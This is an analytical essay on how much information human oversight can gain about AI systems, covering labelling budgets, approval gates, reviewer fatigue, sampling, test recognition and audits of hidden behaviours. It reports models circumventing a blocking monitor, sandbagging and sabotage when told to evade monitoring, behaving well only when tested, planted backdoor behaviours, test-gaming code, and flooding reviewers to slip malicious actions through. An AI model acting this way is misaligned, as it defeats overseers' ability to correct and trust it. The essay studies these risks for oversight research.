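They ask how many different things a person could do in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, and convert the answer into bits. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Meister told The Transmitter that this means the typist could produce roughly 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. The running example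 had 1,024 hypotheses about a person's values, so in principle one second of typing could identify the right one.

Slow fingers do not explain the figure. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about $2^{65}$ arrangements, and one record holder needed 5.5 seconds to take one in, which makes 11.8 bits a second before any turning of the cube for the solution. Zheng and Meister collected rates for a dozen activities, including these:

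| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |

The rates differ by a factor of ten, so "10 bits a second" is an order of magnitude and not a constant of nature.

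The best-known objection comes from the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei. He told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. He also called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. He and J. A. Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, which *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* (Cook, 2026) cites as an example of resistance to the claim. The objection matters little for oversight, because the signals that control balance and movement aren't part of a reviewer's ratings. A more important limitation is that the rate covers only what *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) calls task-relevant information, meaning distinctions that change the outcome of the task, so it excludes the many things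 a reviewer may notice but has no way to express in the task.

The table's estimate of 39 bits a second for speech makes little allowance for context, though a listener receives fewer bits when the words are easier to predict. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to measure how surprising each word was, given up to 128 tokens of preceding conversation. The word "protein" is rare, for example, but not surprising after "people need to eat more fish, which provides healthy". They found an average of 4.0 bits per word and 13 bits a second across about 55,000 twelve-word stretches of recorded English conversation. This is an average for casual talk, not a maximum. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a framework for work shared between people and AI agents, puts the practical ceiling for spoken instructions near 20 bits a second.

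### A labelling budget

At 10 bits a second, a person could convey 36,000 bits in an hour, but labelling conveys far less. An annotator who reads 250 words a minute and compares two answers totalling 1,000 words takes four minutes per comparison and completes 15 an hour. At the 0.36 bits per comparison worked out earlier for annotators who agree 73 per cent of the time, the annotator conveys 5.4 bits an hour, about 1/6,700 of the 36,000 possible. An annotator who could decide in 30 seconds without losing accuracy would still convey only 43 bits an hour.

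Labellers spend nearly all of the hour reading, and the label format then discards most of what they have concluded. The limit on human thought doesn't restrict labelling, and neither does the speed of clicking, since people pointing with a mouse managed about 5 to 6 bits a second in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*.

The same assumptions give a budget for a whole labelling programme. The first row below uses the size of HelpSteer3-Preference, counting one comparison per sample. The second row uses the 200,000 labels that conventional training needed in the experiment by Asghari and colleagues, and the third uses the million labels to which they extrapolated.

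| Comparisons | Most they could convey | At 0.36 bits each | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,476 | 40,476 bits | 14,600 bits | 2,700 |
| 200,000 | 200,000 bits | 72,000 bits | 13,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 bits | 360,000 bits | 66,700 |

A typist working at 10 bits a second would produce 14,600 bits, or about 2,900 words of English, in 24 minutes. Many of those bits would concern wording rather than values, but even if only a small fraction concerned values, typing 14,600 bits about values would take far less than 2,700 hours.

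The totals are also optimistic, because they assume that every comparison gives the learner new information. If three annotators who are each right 84 per cent of the time judge the same pair, their verdicts together convey 0.71 bits about which answer is better, which is less than three times the 0.36 bits from one annotator. No number of annotators could convey more than one bit about it. Information from different pairs also overlaps when the pairs test the same underlying preference.

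Developers can collect more judgements by hiring more people, so the second premise does not set a hard limit. A million comparisons would take 33 people about a year, which a large developer can afford, and a thousand people could make 30 million in that time. The premise matters more where judgements are slow or scarce. If a referee needs a week to check a mathematical proof and then returns "correct" or "incorrect", a year of that referee's time yields at most about 50 bits.

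### Approving what agents do

AI agents carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or using other software. Annotators can work through a backlog for months, but an agent may need an answer before it takes its next step. Many agent systems therefore have an approval gate, which pauses an action that looks risky until a person approves or rejects it.

Agents move fast and can act on many systems at once, so a small mistake can cascade, as Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. If one agent proposes an action every ten seconds and a careful review lasts thirty, it takes three people to keep up. A hundred such agents would propose 288,000 actions in an eight-hour day, of which one reviewer could examine 960.

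Each verdict also tends to convey less information than a labeller's choice, because most actions are acceptable. A yes/no verdict carries at most $H_2(a)$ bits, where $a$ is the share of requests the reviewer approves.

| Share approved | Most a verdict conveys on average | From an approval | From a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.32 | 2.3 |
| 93% | 0.37 | 0.10 | 3.8 |
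| 99% | 0.08 | 0.01 | 6.6 |

If users approve 93 per cent of permission prompts, each prompt yields at most 0.37 bits on average, and most of that comes from the rare refusals. The actual amount may be lower, because someone who rejected 7 per cent of requests at random would have the same approval rate but give no information about the requests.

A low number of bits per verdict does not necessarily mean that oversight is bad. If exactly 7 per cent of the actions are harmful and the reviewer stops only those, the verdicts fully identify the harmful actions, and one refusal may have saved a company's database. But the approval rate alone cannot distinguish this reviewer from one who has stopped reading. If an exhausted reviewer catches only a fifth of the harmful actions and approves everything else, the approval rate rises to 98.6 per cent, while the information about which actions are harmful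 falls from 0.37 bits per verdict to 0.06. The approval rate would also rise if the agent had improved.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes two checks. The first is to track whether reviewers disagree with the agent less often over time or as tasks become more complex, which would suggest that they are going along with it. The second is to plant known errors in the agent's output and count how many the reviewers catch. Planted errors give better evidence because the organisation knows the right answer in advance, but checking them uses up some of the attention they are meant to measure.

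### A reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) examines how much attention a human reviewer has and what happens when it runs out. In the paper, an automatic guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. It lets the action through if the score is below a threshold and otherwise escalates it to the reviewer. Lowering the threshold therefore sends the reviewer more actions.

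Turan labelled 125 actions by a coding agent as safe (42), needing approval (52) or to be blocked (31). He chose many of them to be hard. Some were disguised attacks, such as a deletion command hidden in encoded text, and others looked alarming but were harmless. The guard's mistakes had very unequal costs:

| Correct label | Cost of letting it through | Cost of asking a person |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
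| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

Under this scoring, letting all 125 actions through would lose 1,810 points, and escalating them all would lose 73. If an action is either safe or should be blocked, escalating it loses fewer points on average than letting it through once the chance that it should be blocked exceeds 2 per cent. The guard, which used fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest, could not sort the hard cases well enough to do better than escalating everything. To catch every dangerous action, it had to escalate nearly every safe one. A stronger model improved the results only slightly.

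That calculation treats the reviewer as infallible. Turan then replaces the infallible reviewer with one who tires. After $\ell$ reviews, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\big)$$

where $C$ is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews, catches half of the dangerous actions by the fiftieth, and from the sixty-fifth onwards catches one in five.

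Dangerous actions can now get through in two ways. The guard may fail to escalate them, or the reviewer may approve them out of fatigue. Escalating more reduces the first kind of miss and increases the second, so the total is lowest somewhere in between. (Turan counts both "needs approval" and "should be blocked" as dangerous.)

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if everything is escalated |
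|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

More oversight makes the system less safe here because each routine request leaves the reviewer less alert for those that follow. If the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, adding low-risk ones at the end wouldn't affect the reviews already finished, so escalating everything would never be less safe than escalating only some actions. But a working agent needs answers to routine requests before anyone knows what it will propose later, so the reviewer can't sort all the requests by risk first.

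An attacker can exploit the same effect by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. Turan simulated a reviewer with a capacity of 25. With a cautious guard that escalated 88 per cent of routine actions, adding 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40 per cent chance of success. With a guard that escalated 26 per cent, the attack always failed until the attacker had added about 100. At 250, it succeeded 80 per cent of the time with either guard. However, the second guard escalates fewer actions because its threshold is higher, so a malicious action disguised well enough to score below that threshold would go through without anyone seeing it.

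Turan's curve is not based on measurements of human fatigue, and he says the result follows from assuming that reviewers tire. The formula also has no term for rest, so its capacity is best read as the number of reviews between breaks. Two thirds of his actions are dangerous, far more than most agents would propose, so the percentages are a poor guide to real deployments. Real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh. The result still supports the conditional claim that if each review makes the next one less reliable, a policy of asking about everything can be worse than a selective one.

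The labels themselves are uncertain. Turan had a language model classify the actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one 45. These reviewers are again simulated, but they disagree about how much risk to tolerate, and being well rested would not resolve that disagreement.

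Reviewers' attention can lapse for reasons other than fatigue within a day. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors around 55 per cent of the time when the automation was wrong, although they had the information needed to catch the fault. It also argues that people who only review work lose the skill they need to review it, as a lawyer might after two years of checking contracts drafted by AI. If that is right, $C$ also shrinks over months, and breaks would not restore it.

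### Whether a sample is enough

Overseers may not need to check everything. Factories test a fraction of their products, and an opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. Passi and Singh also describe kinds of oversight other than approval gates, such as auditing an agent's work afterwards and steering it while it runs. If overseers can choose what to look at and when, the volume of AI activity may not matter much.

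Checking a random sample is enough to estimate how often something goes wrong. Suppose an agent misfiles 2 per cent of the documents it handles. An overseer who checks 200 at random has a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake, whether the agent handled ten thousand documents or ten million. The overseer can then correct the cause and have the agent redo the work.

Preventing harm is a different task. Let $s$ be the share of actions that overseers check, chosen at random, and let $f$ be the share that are faulty. Before the first faulty action turns up in the sample, the average number of faulty actions that have already gone unchecked is

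$$\frac{1-s}{s}$$

With 1 per cent sampling, an average of 99 faults go unchecked before the first is detected, whatever the fault rate $f$. A rarer fault only takes longer to find. At a fault rate of 2 per cent, the first detection comes after about 5,000 actions on average, and at one in 100,000 it comes after about ten million. Whether 1 per cent sampling is enough therefore depends on whether the organisation can tolerate 99 missed faults. It probably can if each one misfiles a document, but it cannot if each one deletes the only copy of a patient's records. Reducing the expected number to one would mean checking half of all actions.

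Sampling therefore suffices for faults that are frequent and reversible, because overseers find them quickly and can undo the damage. It fails for faults that are rare and irreversible. There the organisation may see no fault in its sample for years, and the first occurrence may be the one that mattered. (How many clean tests it takes to rule out a rare fault is a separate calculation, which belongs to the audit direction.)

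Sampling need not be random. Overseers could check every irreversible action and only a few of the rest, which would focus their attention where mistakes do the most harm. This is surely better than random checks, and it works well where irreversible actions are few and easy to recognise, such as payments above a certain sum. It is less dependable for a general-purpose agent. Turan's guard had the job of choosing what a person should see, but could not do it safely on the hard cases. A filter that scores one action at a time may also miss harm that arises from a sequence of steps that each look acceptable, as when an agent reads a password, writes it to a file and later publishes the folder.

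Sampling can handle more faults if more actions are reversible, for instance because backups are kept or deletions are delayed. AI reviewers can also reduce the number of cases people need to check by examining everything and passing on only the doubtful ones, but this helps only if people can trust those reviewers. An audit after the event also needs an accurate record to sample from, so *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions, since the two can differ.

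## What a judgement reveals about a model's values

Developers test a model partly to learn how it will behave in situations they haven't tested. The mutual information $I(W;Y)$ between the model's values $W$ and the verdict $Y$ on its behaviour measures how much a test result helps. The verdict can't carry more information about the values than the behaviour does, and it often carries far less.

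### What a pass is worth

Suppose a model is either sound or flawed, and the overseer considers the two equally likely. A sound model never misbehaves, while a flawed one misbehaves at random in 1 per cent of tests, and the overseer always notices. The overseer would need one bit of information to find out which kind of model it is.

A failure settles the matter, but only one first test in 200 ends in failure. A pass lowers the probability of a flaw from 50 per cent to 49.7. On average the first verdict conveys

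$$I(W;Y) = H_2(0.005) - \tfrac{1}{2} H_2(0.01) \approx 0.0454 - 0.0404 = 0.005 \text{ bits}$$

If $f$ is the rate at which a flawed model misbehaves, the probability of a flaw after $n$ straight passes is

$$P(\text{flawed} \mid n \text{ passes}) = \frac{(1-f)^n}{1+(1-f)^n}$$

With $f$ at 1 per cent, it takes 458 passes to bring this probability down to 1 per cent.

| How often a flawed model misbehaves | Bits from the first verdict | Passes needed |
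|---|---|---|
| 1 test in 10 | 0.05 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.005 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0005 | 4,593 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00005 | 45,949 |

The number of passes needed is inversely proportional to the fault rate, but grows only with the logarithm of the confidence required. Reducing the probability of a 1-in-100 flaw to one in a million takes 1,375 passes, about three times the earlier figure of 458. An overseer who initially thought a flaw only 10 per cent likely would need 239 passes instead of 458. The rarity of the fault therefore matters much more than the overseer's initial suspicion or standard of proof.

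Passing enough tests to make one fault rate unlikely also does little to rule out a lower one. After 458 passes, the probability of a flaw that appears once in 10,000 cases has fallen only from 50 per cent to 48.9. A model with that flaw would misbehave about 100 times a day if it handled a million requests daily. Reducing the probability to 1 per cent would take 45,949 passes. At four minutes per test, the time allowed earlier for a labeller's comparison, that would take one person about a year and a half. Automatic grading can make so many tests practical, provided that the grader recognises misbehaviour. If it detects only half of the misbehaviour, the number of passes needed doubles.

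OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several tests in which Astra, the company's most capable model, had no failures. In one, a second model blocked a request from the model being tested. The older GPT-5.6 Sol then tried to get round the block in 5 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that these results do not establish that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere.

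Another set of results in the same document suggests why. In simulated workplaces, Astra disrupted a service in 0.0 per cent of cases, and in 0.3 per cent when OpenAI added instructions about when to ask for approval. Disruption was probably rare in both conditions and happened not to appear in the first. The instructions probably didn't make Astra more disruptive.

### Models that recognise tests

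So far a flawed model has misbehaved at random. Suppose instead that it can always tell when someone is testing it, and then behaves well. Flawed and sound models now both pass every test, so the mutual information between the verdict and whether the model is flawed is zero. After a million passes, the probability of a flaw is still 50 per cent.

If the model recognises only some tests, passing them is still some evidence about its values. A flawed model that recognises 90 per cent of tests, and misbehaves in 1 per cent of the others, fails one test in 1,000. The overseer then needs 4,593 passes, compared with 458 if the model recognised none of the tests.

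Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the general result as an identifiability problem. Two hypotheses about a model's values are equivalent under a set of tests if they give every possible test record the same probability. Good results then show only that the model belongs to a class of models that comply under those tests, some of which may behave differently elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to comply fully when it was stated explicitly in the prompt that an evaluation was under way, and found that its behaviour became less clear-cut when this was only implied. This shows that such models can exist and that ordinary fine-tuning can produce them, but not how often they arise when nobody is trying to make one.

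The result holds even if the model has no intent to deceive. A model may behave differently under test simply because its safety training used prompts that look like tests. If all the tests look that way, evaluators can't use them to distinguish this case from strategic deception.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well current models recognise tests. The researchers showed 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. After each transcript, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the purpose was to get a task done or to measure performance. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. They then calculated the AUROC, the chance that a random evaluation transcript scores higher than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

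The 12 models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best. The wording of the questions affected the scores, and a fixed set that suited one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08. In a separate experiment, six models each judged real-use transcripts from all six, and which model had written a transcript accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in scores. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. A model can therefore seem good at recognising tests when it is partly recognising another model's style.

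Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. But a flawed model wouldn't need perfect recognition to pass. Suppose it misbehaves only when the signs of real use are strong, and the strength of those signs follows two bell curves of equal width, one for tests and one for real use. With an AUROC of 0.89, it could set its threshold so that it mistook only 1 per cent of tests for real use and still recognised 28 per cent of real cases. If it misbehaved in 1 per cent of the cases it took to be real, it would do so once in 10,000 tests and once in about 360 real cases. The overseer would need about 46,000 straight passes to rule out such a flaw.

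Models often give no written sign that they have recognised a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for an internal signal of this recognition in six openly available models. They used 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. Averaging the differences in the model's internal activity gave a direction that separated real chats from benchmark questions. In every model, it did so with an AUROC above 0.7 at that model's best layer. They also used another model to check 3,000 replies from each of the six, and it found no mention of being tested in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's replies.

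The two measures barely agreed on individual prompts. Their mutual information stayed below 0.04 nats (about 0.06 bits), roughly what a random direction gave. This was partly inevitable, because the written signs were so rare that their scores could carry at most 0.02 to 0.34 bits, depending on the model. Even so, an overseer who relied on the replies would have learned almost nothing about the internal signal.

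Reports on the most capable models also describe evaluation awareness. Anthropic says that the rate in Claude Mythos 5 is significant and that the awareness is "not always verbalized". For the earlier Mythos Preview, the online summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic's analysis of internal activity found signs that the model suspected a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. According to Forkast, a trade news site, the independent evaluator Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of its samples from Astra at high reasoning effort. The news site Transformer reported Apollo's conclusion that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". This is close to the zero-information case.

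A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. One way to check whether recognition matters is to suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested and repeat the test. Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4.6, and *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, quotes the results. Misaligned behaviour rose modestly in some areas, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and changed little in others. Ordinary tests may therefore have made the model look somewhat safer than it is. Anthropic also offers a more innocent explanation, that suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots malicious requests. If so, the suspicion would protect users in real use too. The experiment is also weakened because the intervention reduced what the model wrote about being tested more than it reduced the unwritten awareness.

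### Choosing situations that tell models apart

The simplest way to learn more from each test is to choose situations in which a flawed model would often misbehave. If it failed half the time instead of once in 100 tests, the first verdict would provide 0.31 bits of information, and seven passes in a row would be enough, instead of 458.

OpenAI built a test of this kind after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Very hard cybersecurity problems had been central to the incident, so OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from the ExploitGym benchmark and planted an easier, illegitimate target near each one. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4 per cent of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra made no such attacks. If the only concern were that Astra might attack as often as Sol, and the initial probability of that were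 50 per cent, six runs without an attack would reduce it to below 1 per cent.

The test is informative because OpenAI already knew what it was looking for. It provides much less evidence about flaws nobody has thought of, or about models that recognise a planted target.

A much older line of work asks when a short test can settle the question completely. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, wanted something like a driving test that a person could give to any robot. They call a robot aligned to within $\epsilon$ if, from every starting state $s$, its behaviour $\pi'$ earns almost as much of the person's reward $R$ as the best possible behaviour would:

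$$V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi'}_R(s) \le \epsilon$$

A short test of exact alignment ($\epsilon = 0$) is possible under two main conditions. First, the robot must be rational, meaning that it always chooses actions that maximise some reward function of its own. Second, its reward function and the person's must be weighted sums of the same known features, so that they can differ only in the weights.

One example is a small grid with a green goal, white ground and blue water, to which the person assigns 50, −1 and −50 points. The tester asks the robot to choose between pairs of routes. If the robot has weights $w'$, and $\Phi(\xi)$ counts how much of each feature a route $\xi$ contains (discounting later steps), then preferring route B to route A means

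$$w' \cdot \big(\Phi(\xi_B) - \Phi(\xi_A)\big) > 0$$

Each answer rules out every set of weights on one side of a plane. In this grid, two answers are enough to ensure that any robot giving both will take routes that are best by the person's standards. One answer shows that the robot prefers reaching the goal to wandering over more white ground, and the other shows that it prefers crossing white ground to crossing water. A robot whose weights were all twice the person's would rightly pass, because doubling every weight doesn't change how it behaves.

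The test is short because it checks only whether the robot's values are good enough for this grid, which takes far less information than finding out what they are. Brown and colleagues also prove that two queries can verify approximate alignment across an infinite family of environments with the same states and reward, whereas the number of queries needed to learn the reward grows with the logarithm of the number of states. But in each of these two queries, the tester designs the environment and sees the robot's entire policy in it, which may amount to thousands of bits.

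The conditions of the test matter more than the number of queries. If the tester can only watch which action the robot takes in a given state, exact verification is impossible, because the robot might choose differently next time. The preference test also assumes that the robot's answers reflect its real reward function, so a robot that lied about its preferences would pass. In simulated driving, the best tests that Brown and colleagues built from a synthetic person's preferences were 100 per cent accurate, one of them with only six questions. A pilot study with real human preferences reached 72 per cent accuracy. For a language model, nobody has a list of features equivalent to goal, ground and water.

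### Reading the reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they act, and an overseer who reads it can learn why a model passed as well as whether it did. A tendency may also appear more often in a model's reasoning than in its actions. In OpenAI's test with planted targets, Astra considered the possibility of other agents and of contacting them in just under 4 per cent of runs, but arguably tried to make contact in only 0.2 per cent. To rule out such a tendency, an overseer would need about 113 clean transcripts if they treated the thought as a warning sign, compared with about 2,300 if they watched only for attempts.

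This works only if the written reasoning reflects what drives the behaviour. OpenAI found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. These tests show what Astra can do when told to, and OpenAI says it has seen no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. Forkast reports that monitors which saw only actions did better with Astra than with its predecessor, so Astra may not be harder to monitor by every method.

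A less revealing chain of thought also makes other measurements harder to interpret. When OpenAI simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, a judge examining the chain of thought raised about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that drop could be due to Astra writing down less of what would count against it. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because tests that score actions directly also show large improvements.

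### Looking inside the model

A model's weights determine how it responds to every possible input, so an overseer who has the weights has all the information about the model's values. But mutual information doesn't measure how hard that information is to extract. Similarly, the state of a scrambled Rubik's cube determines its solution, but someone who can see the cube may still be unable to work the solution out.

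The best evidence on how much people can find out about a model today comes from experiments in which researchers plant a flaw and see whether an auditor finds it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

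They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on 40,000 invented documents that described the model behaving that way. Many of the models confessed when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues report in their announcement that models trained on documents confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on 9 per cent. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. The weaker method had the model imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them make 56 models.

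The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one other tool. After a fixed amount of work it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. In each configuration, the auditor made 16 attempts at each model.

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
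| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the target's answer for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Pushing the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use the target's internals. In each, a helper model writes a large and varied batch of prompts, runs the target on all of them and gives the auditor the results. For example, the model that favoured Anthropic staff behaves normally with everyone else, so ordinary chat rarely exposes it. But when asked to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the auditor the clue it needed. With the tool that uses this kind of prompt, the auditor found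 the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

Five tools did use internals, but they helped only with the easiest targets, which were models trained on documents and then with the weaker concealment method. On these, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. One of them, a sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal activity into features with readable labels. On a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, it showed features about AI governance, and the auditor's successes rose from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. After the stronger concealment training, however, the five tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 points on average. On the hardest targets, which were models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment, no tool of any kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

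Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained good evidence of the hidden behaviour, regardless of what the auditor did with it. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the auditor. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations.

Sometimes the auditor hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion without a helper, the auditor never tried it. Tools also distracted the auditor. After reading Petri's reports, it questioned the target about a third as often as usual. Models pushed towards honesty falsely reported faults, and the auditor followed these false leads. In other cases the auditor had the evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis. One target cheated on programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to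 the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

This is consistent with the data processing inequality. A tool's output limits what an auditor can conclude from it, but the auditor may fall well short of that limit. Identifying one behaviour from a known list of 14 takes only 3.8 bits, and an auditor that had the list could choose ten entries at random and succeed 71 per cent of the time. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded 58 per cent of the time. Its main difficulty was that it had no list, and an overseer examining a new model has none either.

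The figures could understate how well future audits will work, because a more capable auditor may use the same tools better. They could also overstate it, because Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training leaves readable traces inside a model, so a flaw that developed gradually throughout training might be harder to find than a planted one.

### From good behaviour to good values

Suppose an overseer knew for certain that a model had behaved well in every test and hadn't recognised any of them as tests. To conclude that the model has good values, the overseer would still have to assume something about how its behaviour in those tests relates to its behaviour elsewhere. If two hypotheses about the model's values predict the same behaviour in every test, the results can't change their relative probability, so any reason to prefer one must come from the overseer's prior.

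In the running example, suppose the model acts on its own list of ten answers to the ten trade-offs, and the overseer has confirmed that six of them match the person's. The other four are untested.

| Prior over the model's 1,024 possible lists | Probability that all ten match, after six matches |
|---|---|
| All lists equally likely | 6% |
| Half on a complete match, the rest spread evenly | 99% |
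| Half on a complete match, a tenth on "right on these six, wrong on the other four", the rest spread evenly | 83% |

The observations are identical in all three rows. With the first prior, the six matches give no information about the other four trade-offs. With the second, they are strong evidence about those four, because a model that had not learned the whole list would probably have failed to match by then. The third prior gives some weight to a model that behaves well only on the trade-offs tested. The probability of that particular list rises from 10 to 17 per cent as the model passes, because the tests rule out most of the alternatives but cannot rule out that list.

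Every method of auditing makes some assumption of this kind. The pass/fail calculation assumes that the model misbehaves at the same rate in tests as in use. Brown and colleagues assume rationality and shared features, and they say that rationality lets them extrapolate to new situations. OpenAI built several of Astra's tests after training, so that the situations would be unfamiliar to it, and takes the results as "some evidence of generalization". This is a reasonable way to support the assumption, but only for situations that resemble the new tests.

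Behavioural tests, like any finite set of observations, cannot logically guarantee anything about the next case. They can still be useful evidence, since people trust bridges, medicines and colleagues on the strength of past performance. But trust in a colleague also draws on long experience of other people, and engineers know why a bridge that holds one lorry will hold another. There is less comparable knowledge about AI models. Developers also revise a model until it does well on their tests, which selects both for good values and for good behaviour confined to tests. How often training produces good behaviour only on tests is an empirical question, and it probably matters more to the value of a clean test record than the number of tests does.

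Even a failed test needs interpretation. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it recognises that its actions there have no consequences. An overseer who saw it delete a simulated company's files would then learn something about how it treats simulations, but perhaps very little about what it would do with a real company's files.

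## How many bits it takes to specify human values

The third premise of the general argument is that a good enough description of what people value takes many bits. Marklund and colleagues derive a number by asking how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain before a very capable agent can maximise it safely. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, derives another by asking how much information people and AI systems must exchange before they agree. Both numbers depend heavily on how people's preferences about different situations are related.

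### Defining a catastrophe

In the model of Marklund and colleagues, an agent chooses a policy and the environment turns it into an outcome, such as everything that happens on a power grid over a year. The designer's preferences are represented by a true reward function $r^*$, which gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The agent never sees $r^*$ and instead has a proxy reward function $\hat r$, which the designer may have written by hand or trained on people's choices. The agent learns exactly how the environment works, then picks the policy with the highest average proxy reward. The designer cares about $\hat V$, the average true reward of that policy.

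Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. In one, an agent has no information about either the environment or the designer's preferences. Their example is a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there. The best average true reward such an agent can earn is the "contemporary value" $V_0$, which roughly corresponds to the state of affairs before anyone deploys an AI.

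An agent may instead understand the environment perfectly but maximise a score unrelated to what people want. If a random network scored a superintelligent robot's camera images, the robot would rearrange the world into whatever scored highest. The "primordial value" $\bar V$ is the best average true reward from such an arbitrary score. Marklund and colleagues expect it to be close to zero and far below $V_0$. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between $\bar V$ and $V_0$.

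On this definition, causing a catastrophe takes competence. A coding agent that makes random changes to a power grid's software will rarely get one accepted. A highly capable agent that is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then edit the simulator so that the tests still pass.

The model also needs a measure of how likely an outcome is to be possible at all. The attainability of an outcome is the chance that a capable agent aiming for it would bring it about, averaged over the environments that the agent might turn out to face:

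$$p_{\text{att}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{\pi} \rho^*(o \mid \pi)\Big]$$

where $\rho^*(o \mid \pi)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ leads to outcome $o$. An outcome described down to the last sensor reading has a very low attainability, because the agent controls only some of the details.

### The bound and its proof

Theorem 1 makes three main assumptions. The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution. The designer's preferences are independent of what the agent can bring about. The designer also fixes the proxy without any information about which environment the agent will face. If the agent nevertheless keeps $\hat V$ at or above the threshold, then

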